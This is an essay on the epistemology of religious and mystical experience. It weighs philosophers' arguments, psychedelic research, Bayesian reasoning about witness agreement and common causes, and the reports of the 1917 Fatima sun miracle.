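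Defenders of mystical experience can reply that the drug might let people perceive something real that they normally can't. After taking mescaline, the writer Aldous Huxley suggested that the brain normally acts as a "reducing valve" that shuts out most of reality, and that the drug opens it. If so, what people experience would be real even though it depends on the dose, just as the sounds people hear through a hearing aid are real even though they depend on its volume. A religious believer can add that God made the brain and may have meant it to respond to the drug in this way. The cause of the experience would then not exist without God, so nobody can assume that it would work the same way if God didn't exist.

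Both replies describe real possibilities, and they show that the argument isn't a proof. But people can check a hearing aid against other evidence, such as the speaker's lip movements. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to check whether a drug opens a valve or just changes how the brain works. Researchers can vary the dose, but they can't compare a world that has an ultimate unity with one that doesn't.

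At Johns Hopkins, 61% of volunteers had a mystical experience. A sceptic will treat this as a false-alarm rate and a believer as a hit rate, but anyone who knows the rate should give the next similar volunteer a 61% chance of a mystical experience, whether or not everything is one. If that volunteer does have the experience, it hardly changes the odds that everything is one. If there is evidence here, it lies in the fact that human brains can have such experiences at all. How surprising that would be in a purely physical universe is a matter of judgement, though drugs that disrupt the ordinary sense of self could plausibly make people feel at one with everything in any universe.

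### Letheby and Jylkkä on metaphysical insights

The philosopher Chris Letheby considers the common metaphysical insights probably mistaken. In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), he starts from naturalism, roughly the view that only the natural world exists and that science is the best guide to it. The universal consciousness or divine ground of being that people believe they have encountered doesn't fit this view. But he argues that they can still learn about their own minds, which they are better placed to understand than the cosmos. For example, they may discover at first hand that the ordinary sense of self can fall away while experience continues, or notice a feeling they have long avoided.

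Jylkkä argues that naturalism leaves more room for mystical claims than Letheby allows. "All is one" could mean that everything consists of the same basic kind of stuff, which physicalists already believe. Jylkkä also thinks science can't capture everything about nature. A completely colour-blind scientist could know every scientific fact about colour vision and still learn something new on first seeing red. Science describes things through observations and models, but people know their own consciousness by being conscious. If consciousness is a physical process, then each person knows a small part of physical reality from the inside, and a psychedelic may make them more aware of that part.

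Even so, Jylkkä sees no good explanation of how a process inside one brain could reveal the nature of everything outside it, and calls this the "hard problem" of mysticism. Stace tried to solve it by considering a state of consciousness with no content. He argued that if nothing in that state distinguishes the self from the rest of reality, the two must be the same. Jylkkä objects that a state can seem empty when it isn't, since a brain process is still producing it. Similarly, someone floating in a dark, silent tank may not feel where their body ends and the water begins, even though the boundary is still there.

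Jylkkä therefore concludes that some mystical claims may be compatible with science but that nobody can verify them. Neither Jylkkä nor Letheby thinks that the experience justifies a belief about the whole of reality. They differ mainly over the prior probability of the claims, which Letheby considers low, while Jylkkä points out that nobody can verify physicalism either. A physicalist could answer that physical explanations have a long record of success, including for many things that once seemed to require a spirit. That seems a fair reason to favour physicalism, though the example of the colour-blind scientist suggests that its record is weakest on consciousness.

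Making a mystical claim fit science can also remove what made it exciting. If "all is one" means only that everything is made of the same stuff, it may well be true, but people can learn it from a physics book. Saint Teresa, whom Jylkkä quotes through Stace, made a much larger claim when she said she perceived how all things are contained in God. Everything being made of the same stuff would do little to support that.

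### Benefit and truth

Even if mystical experiences are misleading, they may help people. In *Rapid and sustained symptom reduction following psilocybin treatment for anxiety and depression*, a 2016 trial with cancer patients, those who had stronger mystical experiences tended to improve more. *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* (2026) cites a review of 44 studies in which stronger mystical experiences accompanied most of the reported benefits, but adds that the link seems considerably weaker outside clinical trials.

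If the benefits of psychedelics depend on false beliefs, doctors face what philosophers call the comforting delusion objection. *Belief Now, True Belief Later* (Caporuscio, 2022) describes it as the worry that psychedelics help people only by making them believe in something like a divine consciousness, which probably doesn't exist.

Some evidence links such beliefs to higher wellbeing. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* (Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern, 2024) reports a survey of 629 people who had taken psychedelics. Those who took them more often were somewhat more likely to accept idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, and people who accepted idealism reported somewhat higher wellbeing. The estimated link from psychedelic use through idealism to wellbeing was tiny, at 0.019 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. The survey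 also collected all its data at one time, so happier people may find idealism more appealing, rather than idealism making people happier. Its measure of idealism included the statement "Love is the fundamental nature of reality", which a cheerful person might accept without holding any theory of matter.

Other findings suggest that people can benefit without changing their beliefs about the nature of reality. *Embracing change* (2025) compared long-term ayahuasca users with non-users and found that greater acceptance of impermanence helped explain the two groups' different attitudes to death, whereas metaphysical beliefs didn't play the role some theories predict.

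Whichever explanation is right, feeling better is very weak evidence that the belief is true. A dying patient who becomes convinced that a loving cosmic consciousness awaits her will probably be less afraid whether or not it exists. Her belief can't bring it into existence, but believing something about oneself can help make it true. Someone who comes to believe that she can stop smoking, for example, may be more likely to stop.

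Carhart-Harris and Friston suggest treating insights under psychedelics as "psychologically real", without settling whether they are true. A therapist can often do this safely, but not always. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* (2022) gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand who suddenly feels certain during a session that her dead mother burned her with a cigarette when she was an infant. That belief could change how she remembers her mother and how she treats the rest of her family, so she has good reason to look for a hospital record before accepting it.

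## Is it rational to trust how things seem?

A hospital record might settle whether a mother burned her infant daughter's hand, but nobody could check whether the widow's dead husband was in the living room that evening. If people should believe only what they can check, the widow should give up her belief that he was. Some philosophers think this standard is far too strict. They hold that people may believe what seems true to them until they find a reason to doubt it, and that this applies equally to seeing a chair and to sensing God or a dead husband.

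### Innocent until proved guilty

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne gave the best-known version of this view in *The Existence of God* (1979). His principle of credulity says that "if it seems (epistemically) to a subject that x is present", then x probably is present, unless there are special reasons for doubt (quoted in Sanderson, *Arguments from Religious Experience*, 2025). "Epistemically" means that the experience inclines the person to believe that x is present. A straight stick looks bent in water, but it doesn't seem bent in this sense to someone who knows about the illusion.

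Swinburne's principle applies to the widow even though she neither saw nor heard her husband, because he allows for experiences without sensations. He compares them to a strong impression that the hand behind one's back is facing up.

Swinburne accepts several reasons for doubt, or defeaters. The person may have been in an unreliable state, for example after taking LSD, or similar claims may have turned out false in similar circumstances. There may also be strong evidence that the thing apparently perceived wasn't there, or that it didn't cause the experience even if it was. Swinburne thinks that most religious experiences have none of these problems, and that sceptics have the burden of showing otherwise. He adds a principle of testimony, by which things are probably as other people report them unless there are special reasons for doubt.

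The American philosopher William Alston defended whole ways of forming beliefs, which he called doxastic practices, rather than single experiences. In *Religious Experience and Religious Belief* (Alston, 1982), he compares forming beliefs about objects through the senses with the Christian practice of forming beliefs about God through religious experience. Each practice has its own ways of rejecting mistakes. For example, if someone reports that God told him to kill all phenomenologists (a school of philosophers), other Christians will dismiss the report because they think God would never order this.

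According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Experience*, Alston thinks people may rely on a socially established practice unless it massively contradicts itself or other established practices. This makes him stricter than Swinburne in one respect. If a man hears messages from Mars in the hum of his fridge, Swinburne needs to find a defeater, but Alston can point out that the man's way of forming beliefs isn't established.

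Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism is broader than either view. In *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001) and later work, he argues that if something seems true to a person, this gives them at least some justification for believing it, as long as they have no defeater. The principle covers memories and intuitions as well as perceptions. It is also weaker than Swinburne's, because a person can have some justification for a belief that is still probably false.

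### Why not ask for proof first?

All three philosophers argue that people who demand proof before trusting any experience will have to stop trusting their eyesight too. Alston makes the point with a bottle of milk in his debate with Evan Fales in *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Religion* (Peterson and VanArragon 2020). Someone might try to prove that the senses are reliable by pointing out how well they help people make predictions. People who have learned that milk keeps longer in the cold can correctly predict that a bottle in the fridge will outlast one on the table. But they check the prediction by looking, smelling and tasting, so the proof relies on the senses it was supposed to support. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. Tests of memory have the same problem, since people have to remember the earlier results.

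The philosopher C. D. Broad argued in 1953 that treating mystics' experiences differently from ordinary perception would be inconsistent (Burns, 2016, *The appearance of God*). Huemer argues that people who reject phenomenal conservatism do so because the objections to it seem right to them, so they rely on how things seem while denying that they are entitled to.

This is a good argument against demanding proof of everything. The widow can't prove her eyes work without using her senses, and it would be absurd for her to doubt the chair for that reason. But it doesn't follow that every kind of experience deserves the same trust. A circular test can still fail, as it would have if the milk in the fridge had soured first. If people's predictions had kept failing, they would have had reason to think something was wrong with their senses or their reasoning.

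The philosophers also disagree about how much initial trust an experience deserves. Gary Gutting thinks an experience of God is significant evidence but not enough by itself to justify belief, and Gale (1994) agrees in *Swinburne's Argument from Religious Experience*. The widow's case supports this more modest view. With the invented numbers used earlier, her feeling triples the odds that her husband is there but leaves the probability at 0.3%. Swinburne could reply that such a low prior is itself a defeater. That seems fair, but then whether she should believe he was there depends mostly on how likely it was to begin with.

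### Rowe and Losin on delusive experiences

In 1982, William Rowe objected that people know how to tell when they have misperceived a chair, but not when they have misperceived God. If several people with good eyesight look at the same spot in good light and see no chair, someone who says there is one is probably mistaken. But God may choose to appear to one person and not to another standing beside them, so the second person's failure to perceive God is little evidence that the first was mistaken. Rowe concluded that the principle of credulity should apply only where people know how to check for reasons to doubt an experience.

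In *Experience of God and the Principle of Credulity*, Losin (1987) replies that people usually detect one false perception by trusting another. A hiker sees a bear in the distance, walks closer and sees that it is a stump. The hiker can't prove that the closer look is accurate, but relies on it anyway. Believers could similarly assume for the time being that some experiences of God are genuine and reject others that conflict with them. Saint Teresa of Ávila looked for ways to distinguish God's messages from the devil's. The philosopher William Wainwright lists tests that Christians have used, such as whether the experience makes the person wiser and humbler, whether it has good effects on others, and whether it agrees with orthodox teaching.

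Losin shows that Rowe was wrong to say that believers cannot identify false experiences. But he admits that most of their tests assume the truth of some religious or moral teaching, so they are less useful for comparing religions. Also, the hiker could walk up the hill and find a stump even if he was sure there was a bear, whereas a believer who compares a vision with church teaching learns only whether the two are consistent. If the teaching is false, believers who use this test will tend to accept false visions and reject any true ones.

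The widow could use a test like this. If a presence felt cruel, she might decide it wasn't her husband, because he was kind. That could help her tell him from some other spirit, but it wouldn't help her tell whether any spirit was there.

### Martin on failing to experience God

Many people have tried to experience God and failed. Martin (1986), in *The Principle of Credulity and Religious Experience*, argued that if Swinburne's principle is right, there should also be a negative principle that if something seems absent, it probably is. He wanted to show that people who count experiences of God as evidence can't ignore experiences of God's absence. He didn't think either kind of experience settles whether God exists.

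Swinburne replied that the apparent absence of a table is evidence that there isn't one only if one has looked everywhere in the room and would have noticed a table if it were there. Adams and Robson (2015), in *Does absence make atheistic belief grow stronger?*, quote a similar argument by Kai-man Kwan, who argues that seeing one cow is enough to show that cows exist, but seeing a field without cows doesn't show that there are none.

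Adams and Robson point out that the cow is a poor comparison because a cow can be in one field and not another, while God is supposed to be everywhere. They also distinguish failing to experience something from experiencing its absence. Someone looking for a book may fail to see it without having the impression that it is missing. Believers who feel abandoned by God usually mean that God isn't comforting or guiding them, which is compatible with God's existence. But some people experience the whole world as indifferent or meaningless. Adams and Robson argue that if a sense of order in the world can justify belief in God when theism is true, then a sense of disorder can justify disbelief when atheism is true.

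Failed searches for God are also evidence, and their strength depends on how often seekers would succeed if God exists. Suppose one sincere seeker in ten would have an experience of God if God exists, and none would if God doesn't. The probability of a failed search is then 0.9 if God exists and 1 if not, so each failure is only very slight evidence against God. If nine seekers in ten would succeed, the probability of failure would be 0.1 if God exists, and each failure would be strong evidence against God. Sanderson mentions monks who spend their lives preparing for an experience of God and never have one.

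Swinburne replies that God may choose not to appear to everyone. That may be so, but the less likely God is to appear to a seeker, the less the seeker's experience supports God's existence, unless false experiences are rarer too. Swinburne and Caroline Franks Davis, who defends a similar view in *The Evidential Force of Religious Experience* (1989), both treat religious experience as one part of a larger case for God. They can therefore accept that failed searches count against God's existence and still think the evidence as a whole favours belief.

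### Is sensing God like seeing a chair?

Gale argues that the principle of credulity applies only to perception, and that sensing God isn't perception. A chair is located in space, where different people can see it from different sides. God isn't, so Gale doubts that anyone could tell whether two people had experienced the same being or two similar ones.

Gale also complains that religious experiences face tests that they can pass but not fail. Swinburne counts it in favour of an experience when other people have similar ones, but says little follows when they don't. Probability theory supports part of this complaint. If agreement makes a claim more probable, a lack of agreement must make it less probable, though perhaps by very little. Swinburne concedes that an experience is "somewhat less" good as evidence when it is impossible to find clear evidence against it.

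Another traditional test of a religious experience is whether the person becomes holier. Gale replies that someone who believes she has met God is likely to become holier whether or not she has. If she is equally likely to improve either way, her improvement is not evidence that she met God.

Fales goes further and argues that perception can't justify beliefs without cross-checking, meaning the ways of working out what caused an experience. If he finds a skinned cat on the lawn, several things could have happened to it, so he looks for a bloodied knife, fingerprints and witnesses. Most cross-checking is so automatic that people don't notice it. Someone can just see that the kitchen has a white fridge, but only because they have spent years learning how fridges look from different angles and in different light.

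According to Fales, the best way to cross-check a mystical experience is through prophecy. The prophecy would have to predict something specific and unlikely that the prophet's followers couldn't bring about themselves. There would have to be proof that the prophet made it beforehand, and people outside the prophet's circle would have to confirm that it came true. Fales knows of no recorded prophecy that clearly meets these conditions. He adds that anyone judging a prophet should also count the failed prophecies.

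In his reply, Alston accuses Fales of a double standard. Fales lets people check their senses by using their senses, but says that mystics who check one mystical experience against others are begging the question. Alston calls holding one practice to another's standards "epistemic imperialism". He says that people accept his word that he feels excited, even though they can't check by looking. He also argues that cross-checking can at most reveal what caused an experience. Light, the eye and the chair all help cause the experience of seeing a chair, but people see only the chair. To learn which kind of cause counts as the thing perceived, they must start with some experiences they already accept as genuine.

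Comparing religious experience to excitement doesn't help much, because "I feel excited" is a claim about the speaker's own mind, while "God spoke to me" is a claim about the external world. Fales compares Alston's position to lowering the standard of proof for crimes that are hard to prove. He thinks people should admit they don't know if the evidence isn't available.

Alston's best answer may be in his 1982 article, where he grants that the senses have advantages that Christian practice lacks, such as standard ways of checking beliefs, success at prediction, and use by nearly everyone in much the same way. But suppose that God is too different from created things for people to find regularities in God's behaviour, and appears clearly only to those who meet difficult spiritual conditions. Christian practice would then lack these advantages even if it put people in touch with God, so their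 absence doesn't show that the practice is unreliable.

This is right, but it doesn't show that the practice is reliable. Alston distinguishes between following a practice without violating any intellectual duty and following one that usually leads to true beliefs. In the article, he defends Christian practice only in the first sense. Someone could meet that standard and still be wrong most of the time.

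### Conflicting revelations

Religious experiences also seem to contradict one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people report that ultimate reality is nothingness, others that it is a vast impersonal consciousness, and others that it is a perfect, personal creator. *The Argument from Religious Experience* (Mawson, 2012) calls this diversity the most promising reason to deny religious experiences the usual initial trust.

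Suppose five religions have equal numbers of sincere visionaries, and each religion's account of ultimate reality is incompatible with the other four. At most a fifth of the visionaries can be right. A visionary who knows of nothing that makes her group more reliable than the others should therefore be at most 20% confident in its account. This is stronger than Locke's point about zealots, because it limits how confident each visionary should be.

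Swinburne tries to avoid the problem by arguing that most visionaries encounter the same God under different names. If a Portuguese peasant sees Mary dressed as she is in the local church, rather than as she would have been in ancient Palestine, Swinburne thinks she chose clothes the peasant would recognise. Gale mocks this explanation. Sanderson objects that a Buddhist could equally say that "God" is a Christian name for Nirvana.

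Gale thinks the disagreement about tests is even more damaging. Two people who disagree about the colour of a cup can check by carrying it to the window, because they agree that daylight will help. Christians and Buddhists may disagree about what counts as spiritual growth or which scriptures have authority, so they can't settle their dispute in the same way.

Alston and the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga answer that people inside a religion may have evidence that outsiders lack, much as someone who has travelled to the heart of a jungle has seen things that others haven't. This could be true of one religion, but followers of the others can say the same. Burns concludes more modestly that the conflict is only a partial defeater. It prevents religious experience from establishing the God of any particular religion but leaves some support for a very powerful and good being. That seems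 reasonable for experiences of such a being, but some religious experiences are of nothingness.

### When a belief shapes the experience

The philosopher Susanna Siegel raised a different problem in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2012). Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her belief makes his neutral face look angry, and she takes this as confirmation. Siegel argues that Jill's experience gives her less justification than it normally would, because her belief has produced its own support. This is like spreading a rumour, hearing it back from a neighbour and becoming more certain that it is true.

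A belief could easily shape a private experience that then seems to confirm it. A widow's belief that the dead stay near may make her more likely to sense her husband's presence, and sensing it may then strengthen her belief. Experiments showing that expectations can affect what people see and hear make this plausible, though they don't show how often it happens in grief.

Defenders of phenomenal conservatism reply that Jill doesn't know that her belief has affected her experience. Jack does look angry to her, and it would be odd for her to insist that he looks calm. They conclude that she has some justification, which she loses only if she learns what happened. This reply is convincing that Jill is being reasonable, but it doesn't make her experience good evidence. If Jack would have looked angry to her whatever his mood, the likelihood ratio is 1, whether or not she knows it.

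Beliefs and training can also improve perception. Years of practice change how a scan looks to a radiologist, who may then see a tumour that a beginner would miss. Such an influence helps only if it increases hits more than false alarms. The radiologist can check this against surgery and later scans, and Jill can ask Jack, but the widow has no way to check.

### White's Bayesian objection

Huemer and others think an experience can justify a belief even if the person has no prior reason to think the experience isn't misleading. In *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), Roger White uses probability theory to argue against this. The invented numbers in the widow's case illustrate his argument.

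Before the evening begins, there is a 0.1% chance that her husband will be there, and about a 30% chance that he won't be there but she will feel his presence anyway (the false-feeling hypothesis). When she feels his presence, the probability that he is there rises to 0.3%. But the probability of the false-feeling hypothesis also rises, from 30% to 99.7%, because if it were true, she would feel his presence too.

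An experience can never count against a hypothesis that guarantees it will occur. The feeling therefore can't make the false-feeling hypothesis less probable than it was before. Since her husband can't be there if that hypothesis is true, it limits how confident she can become:

probability that he is there, given the feeling ≤ 1 − prior probability of the false-feeling hypothesis

If she starts out 30% confident that she will have a false feeling of this kind, having the feeling can't make her more than 70% confident that he is visiting, however likely his visit was to begin with. To end up 95% confident, she must have started out at least 95% confident that she wouldn't have a false feeling. The same rule applies to the chair, but she has very little reason to expect a perfect hologram of a chair in her living room, so the limit there is close to 100%.

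James Pryor, a leading defender of the view that White attacked, has questioned whether standard probabilities can properly represent someone who has no opinion about whether they are being fooled. Nicholas Silins accepts that people need some justification for rejecting the possibility that an experience is misleading, but denies that this justification is what enables the experience to justify belief. Silins may be right about that, but White's limit on the widow's confidence still applies if she has good reason beforehand to expect false feelings of presence.

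### What a listener may believe

Even if the widow is entitled to trust her experience, her daughter has only her mother's report of it. *The Epistemology of Religious Testimony* (2015) points out that Swinburne needs both his principle of testimony and his principle of credulity to persuade someone who has never experienced God. The listener has to accept that believers report their experiences truthfully and that those experiences are probably accurate. Mößner and Seidel argue that Swinburne's trust in testimony itself rests on his principle of credulity.

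Swinburne thinks a listener's evidence is only slightly weaker than that of the person who had the experience. Gale agrees, noting that the listener needs to believe only that the experience occurred, not that it was accurate. Burns rejects both of Swinburne's principles and argues instead from phenomenal conservatism. On this view, people who have religious experiences can have direct evidence of God, but a report of such an experience can't give a listener direct evidence. People who have never had one may therefore reasonably disagree with those who have. William James similarly concluded that mystical states may have authority for mystics but not for others.

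The stronger an experience is as evidence, the more a listener can lose by having only a report of it. Suppose that on one in every hundred evenings when the widow feels nothing, she later says she felt her husband, because she misremembers or wants to comfort her daughter. With the usual invented numbers, her feeling has a likelihood ratio of 3 and her report has a ratio of 2.9, so her daughter loses very little. Swinburne is right, then, about weak evidence. But a report of a stronger experience can lose much more. In the invented example of the angel, misdescribed patches of light cut the ratio from 9,000 to about 800.

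### Losing the initial trust

Although Alston and Fales disagree about where justification begins, they agree that an experience doesn't settle the matter. Fales says he would still find good reasons to doubt mystical experiences even if he granted some principle of credulity. Alston says the final verdict on a practice depends on whether anything disqualifies it. They mostly disagree about which defeaters apply.

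The widow could accept all of this. She might at first trust her sense that her husband was there, then learn that about half or more of bereaved people have such experiences. Her daughter will count this as a defeater, but the neighbour won't, because the neighbour thinks many of those experiences are real visits. The widow could also lose her trust in the chair if she found out that her grandson had been filling the house with convincing holograms, though she could soon test the chair by sitting in it and regain that trust.

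## Why agreement between people who share an experience can mislead

Many people can report the same experience and all be wrong if the same thing misled them. The widow's neighbour might defend her by saying that a great many bereaved people have felt the same thing, and surely they can't all be wrong. People make the same argument about crowds who see a miracle, and about mystics in distant countries who all report that everything is one. It can be a very good argument. If ten visitors say there is a chair in the widow's living room, there almost certainly is. But if her grandson had switched on his hologram, all ten would see a chair that isn't there, and so would the next hundred, because they would all be looking at the same projection.

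### How much each extra witness adds

Suppose a person will certainly report an event if it happened, and has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it if it didn't. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 100. If a second such person makes mistakes independently of the first, the chance that both report an event that didn't happen is 1/100 × 1/100, so two reports have a ratio of 10,000. A third such witness raises it to a million. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, points out that agreement also makes each witness more credible than they would be alone.

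The multiplication works only if the witnesses are independent. They aren't if there is a common cause, meaning one factor that makes many people report the same thing. Let c be the probability that, if the claim is false, a common cause makes everyone report the event anyway. If no common cause is at work, each person reports the false event with probability f, independently of the others. There are then two ways for n witnesses to agree on something false. Either a common cause misleads them all, with probability c, or there is no common cause and they all make the same mistake separately, with probability (1 − c) × fⁿ. If everyone would report a true event, this gives:

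likelihood ratio for n witnesses = 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c) × fⁿ)

The table uses an f of 0.01, as in the example above, and three invented values of c.

| Witnesses | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 99 | 9.99 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 2,000 zeros | 100 | 10 |

With a c of 0.1, the second witness raises the ratio by about 9%, and the next 998 add almost nothing. As the number of witnesses grows, fⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the ratio approaches but never exceeds 1/c. Once a few people agree, the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how likely a common cause is.

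Unanimous agreement can even weaken a case. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes an imagined police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the police run the line-up badly, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Suppose the suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty. If 1% of line-ups are badly run, the probability of guilt stays below 95% however many witnesses agree. If one in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Honest witnesses often fail to recognise a culprit, so if all ten pick the same man, something may well be wrong with the line-up. Gunn and colleagues see the same idea in a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty.

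People are not independent witnesses if they talk to one another, expect the same thing, have read the same book, or have eyes and brains that go wrong in the same way. Any of these can be a common cause of their reports, without a trick or conspiracy. The neighbour's bereaved people have mostly never met, but they have all lost someone they lived with or loved, and they all have human brains. If grief would make many of them feel a presence even if the dead were gone, then c is close to 1, and a million such reports together have a ratio only slightly above 1.

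### Whether mystics agree

The philosopher Walter Stace argued in *Mysticism and Philosophy* (1960) that mystical experiences in many religions share a common core. Mystics report a sense of unity, peace and holiness, and of having met something real. They also say the experience is paradoxical and hard to put into words. Stace distinguished the experience from the mystic's interpretation of it. A Christian may speak of union with God, and a Hindu of being identical with Brahman, the ultimate reality in much Hindu thought. Stace thought they could be describing the same experience in the language of their own religions.

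Steven Katz replied in *Language, Epistemology, and Mysticism* (1978) that religious training affects the experience itself and not just the description. "There are NO pure (i.e. unmediated) experiences," he wrote. Mystics spend years learning what to look for and usually find it. For example, Jewish mystics have typically described clinging to God while remaining separate from him, and Buddhists describe a nirvana that involves no God. Katz thought these were different experiences, and that Stace made them look alike by using terms vague enough to cover both.

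The philosopher Robert Forman and others later defended a version of Stace's view. They pointed to reports from several traditions of being awake and aware without any thought, image or sensation. Religious training seems to have nothing to shape in a state without content, which is a reasonable objection to Katz's claim that there are no pure experiences. But the less content an experience has, the less we can learn from it about the universe, so the experiences most likely to be the same everywhere are also the least informative.

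The dispute is hard to settle by asking people. The questionnaire used in psilocybin research draws on Stace's list, so it asks everyone about the same features and can easily make different experiences look alike. Mystics write in the vocabulary of their own religions, which can make similar experiences look different.

Neither answer gives the argument from agreement much support. If Katz is right, mystics agree less than they seem to, and a hundred nuns who have all read Saint Teresa are not independent witnesses. If Stace is right, the agreement is real, but it could arise because mystics all have the same kind of brain and many use similar methods, such as fasting, solitude and long concentration. Stace himself accepted that agreement doesn't prove an experience objective, because people can share an illusion. For example, anyone who presses gently on the side of one eye will see two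 of each object when there is only one.

### Broad and Russell on unusual states

Bertrand Russell thought that mystics' methods were a reason to distrust them. In *Religion and Science* (1935), he wrote that there is no scientific difference between a man who eats little and sees heaven and a man who drinks much and sees snakes. Both are in an abnormal physical condition and so have abnormal perceptions. Russell argued that normal perceptions must correspond to facts to some extent because people need them to survive. He saw no reason to expect this of abnormal ones. He added that an astronomer can show others what he saw by having them look through a telescope with ordinary eyesight, whereas a mystic asks them to change themselves.

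C. D. Broad also compared mystics with drunkards who see snakes, in an essay on arguments for God's existence first published in 1939. He held that if people from different times, places and traditions have similar experiences and interpret them in similar ways, it is reasonable to think they are in touch with something real, unless there is a positive reason to think otherwise. There is such a reason with drunkards, because sober visitors would also see the snakes if they were on the bed. Mystics don't claim to perceive anything that an ordinary observer could see, so other people's failure to see it is not a reason to doubt them. Broad also suggested that a person might need to be slightly "cracked" to have peep-holes into a world beyond the senses.

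Broad is right that an abnormal state could reveal something people normally miss. Evolution gave people the perceptions they needed, and they can't see ultraviolet light or hear most bat calls, so there may be much else they don't perceive. Russell's argument therefore can't show that mystics are wrong. But a random change to something that works usually makes it worse, so an abnormal state is much more likely to distort perception than to extend it.

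Broad's test also leaves the mystics in a weaker position than he thought. Checks showed that the drunkards' snakes weren't there, but nobody has checked the unity that mystics report. The lack of a check is a reason not to call that unity an illusion, but it isn't a reason to believe in it. The drunkards' case also shows that people in the same abnormal state can agree about something that isn't there, and the same may be true of people who take DMT and report meeting similar beings. So Broad needed a reason other than the agreement itself to think that c is low for mystics.

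### The crowd at Fatima

The case that believers often consider the best attested took place near the Portuguese village of Fatima on 13 October 1917. Three children had said the Virgin Mary was appearing to them on the 13th of each month and would perform a great miracle that day. About 70,000 people came and waited in the rain. Around noon the clouds parted, someone pointed to the sky, and people saw a pale sun they could look at without pain. Many said it spun like a firework wheel, turned the crowd different colours and seemed to plunge towards the earth. After about ten minutes it returned to normal.

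In *The Fatima Sun Miracle* (2025), psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reports that about 150 people left accounts, 60 of which he traced to sources he considered sound. Sixteen came from sworn interviews that a local priest began within weeks. Others came from newspapers, including the anti-Catholic *O Século*, whose journalist described the sun trembling and moving abruptly. Alexander found only two people who clearly said they had seen nothing unusual, and about three whose accounts were vague, including a coachman who was apparently feeding his horses at the time. He guesses that 90% to 95% of the crowd saw the effect.

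People who saw nothing may have been less likely to write anything down, but this probably doesn't explain why there are so few negative accounts. Five years later the bishop asked to hear from people who had seen something different or nothing, and anticlerical newspapers would have been glad to print such stories.

A large number of accounts of a spinning sun rules out some explanations. Even if nine people in ten were liable to imagine it, the chance that 150 people picked beforehand would all do so independently is about one in seven million. The witnesses can't all be lying for private reasons either. The case for a miracle would be overwhelming if their accounts had no other possible common cause, but they had the same sun in front of them, the same clouds, the same kind of eyes and the same reason to expect something, and they heard the same shouts.

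The accounts also disagree, and most include only some of the main events. One man saw people turn red and then gold but didn't see the sun rotate, while another heard people mention yellow, green, blue and purple but saw only yellow. Some of these differences could arise because people forgot details or looked at different moments. Still, if coloured light had lit the field, people standing together should have agreed more about its colours. The differences are easier to explain if the colours came from each person's own eyes.

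Leonor Salema Manoel, one of the two clearly negative witnesses, saw nothing unusual in the field at Fatima. But on the drive home that evening, she saw the sun turn light green with a golden rim and spin. Decades later, doctors described a woman who had damaged her eyes by staring at the sun for ten minutes at Medjugorje, a pilgrimage site in Bosnia. She said the sun had turned deep green with a gold rim. The coincidence is small, but it suggests that what people saw may depend more on looking at the sun than on being at Fatima.

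### The distant witnesses

Reports from people who saw the same thing from far away would be much more valuable than reports from another 10,000 people in the field, because the distant witnesses couldn't have heard the crowd. Philippe Dalleur, who teaches philosophy at a pontifical university in Rome, collected four such reports in 2021, from about 6 to 30 miles away. He thinks the crowd saw a bright object a few kilometres from the field and mistook it for the sun. He also measured shadows in a photograph and concluded that they came from a light about 30° above the horizon, whereas the sun was at about 42°. Two people who checked his measurements for Alexander found the shadows too unclear or too few to support this.

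The most impressive witnesses are three from the village of Alburitel, who describe a terrified crowd watching the sun spin and fall. But one of them mentioned that people there had spent the morning blackening glass with candle smoke so they could watch the sun safely. The villagers hadn't heard the shouting at Fatima, but they were expecting a miracle in the sky, and the same rainclouds were probably overhead. Another witness, a woman near Leiria, had wanted to go to Fatima but stayed at home because her husband was an unbeliever. A poet on the coast left no account of his own, but a writer who had interviewed him published one nearly twenty years later.

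Alexander also asks why there aren't more accounts from people who weren't at Fatima. He estimates that about 150,000 of them lived close enough to see such an object, but only four to six left accounts. Many would have been indoors because of the rain, but if the sun made people in one village fear the end of the world, people in nearby villages should have noticed it too.

Ethan Muse, a writer who defends the miracle, has since found further reports, including two from people 120 and 160 kilometres away. Alexander replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima* (2025) that a circle that large includes Lisbon, Porto and Coimbra, where almost no one noticed anything. The extra witnesses therefore make it less likely that people saw a single object in the sky, although they would fit a vision that God gave to selected people. Alexander admits that the Alburitel accounts still puzzle him,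 and they are the best reason in the record for putting c lower than the scene in the field suggests.

### Other crowds that saw the sun spin

Alexander found reports of strange suns at Fatima in 1918, 1920, 1923 and 1925, although Brown (2026) says in a newspaper column, *What does an atheist do if they witness a miracle?*, that the miracle wasn't repeated there. About two months after the original October miracle, the mathematician Gonçalo de Almeida Garrett, one of its best-known witnesses, wrote that everyone was now seeing the sun's rotations "many days and many times". He also mentioned a woman who had seen both the October miracle and a later one and thought them quite different.

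Similar things have happened at other gatherings in honour of the Virgin Mary. At Ghiaie in Italy in 1944, many in a crowd of at least 200,000 reported a whirling, coloured sun. At Lubbock, Texas, in 1988, an organiser went through statements from 247 people and found that 186 had seen the sun spin, 75 had seen the Virgin and 64 had seen Jesus. Nobody knows how he chose the 247, so the figures don't show what share of the crowd saw anything. At Benin City in Nigeria in 2017, people in one large field saw the sun dance, but there are no reports from the rest of the city of about 1.5 million.

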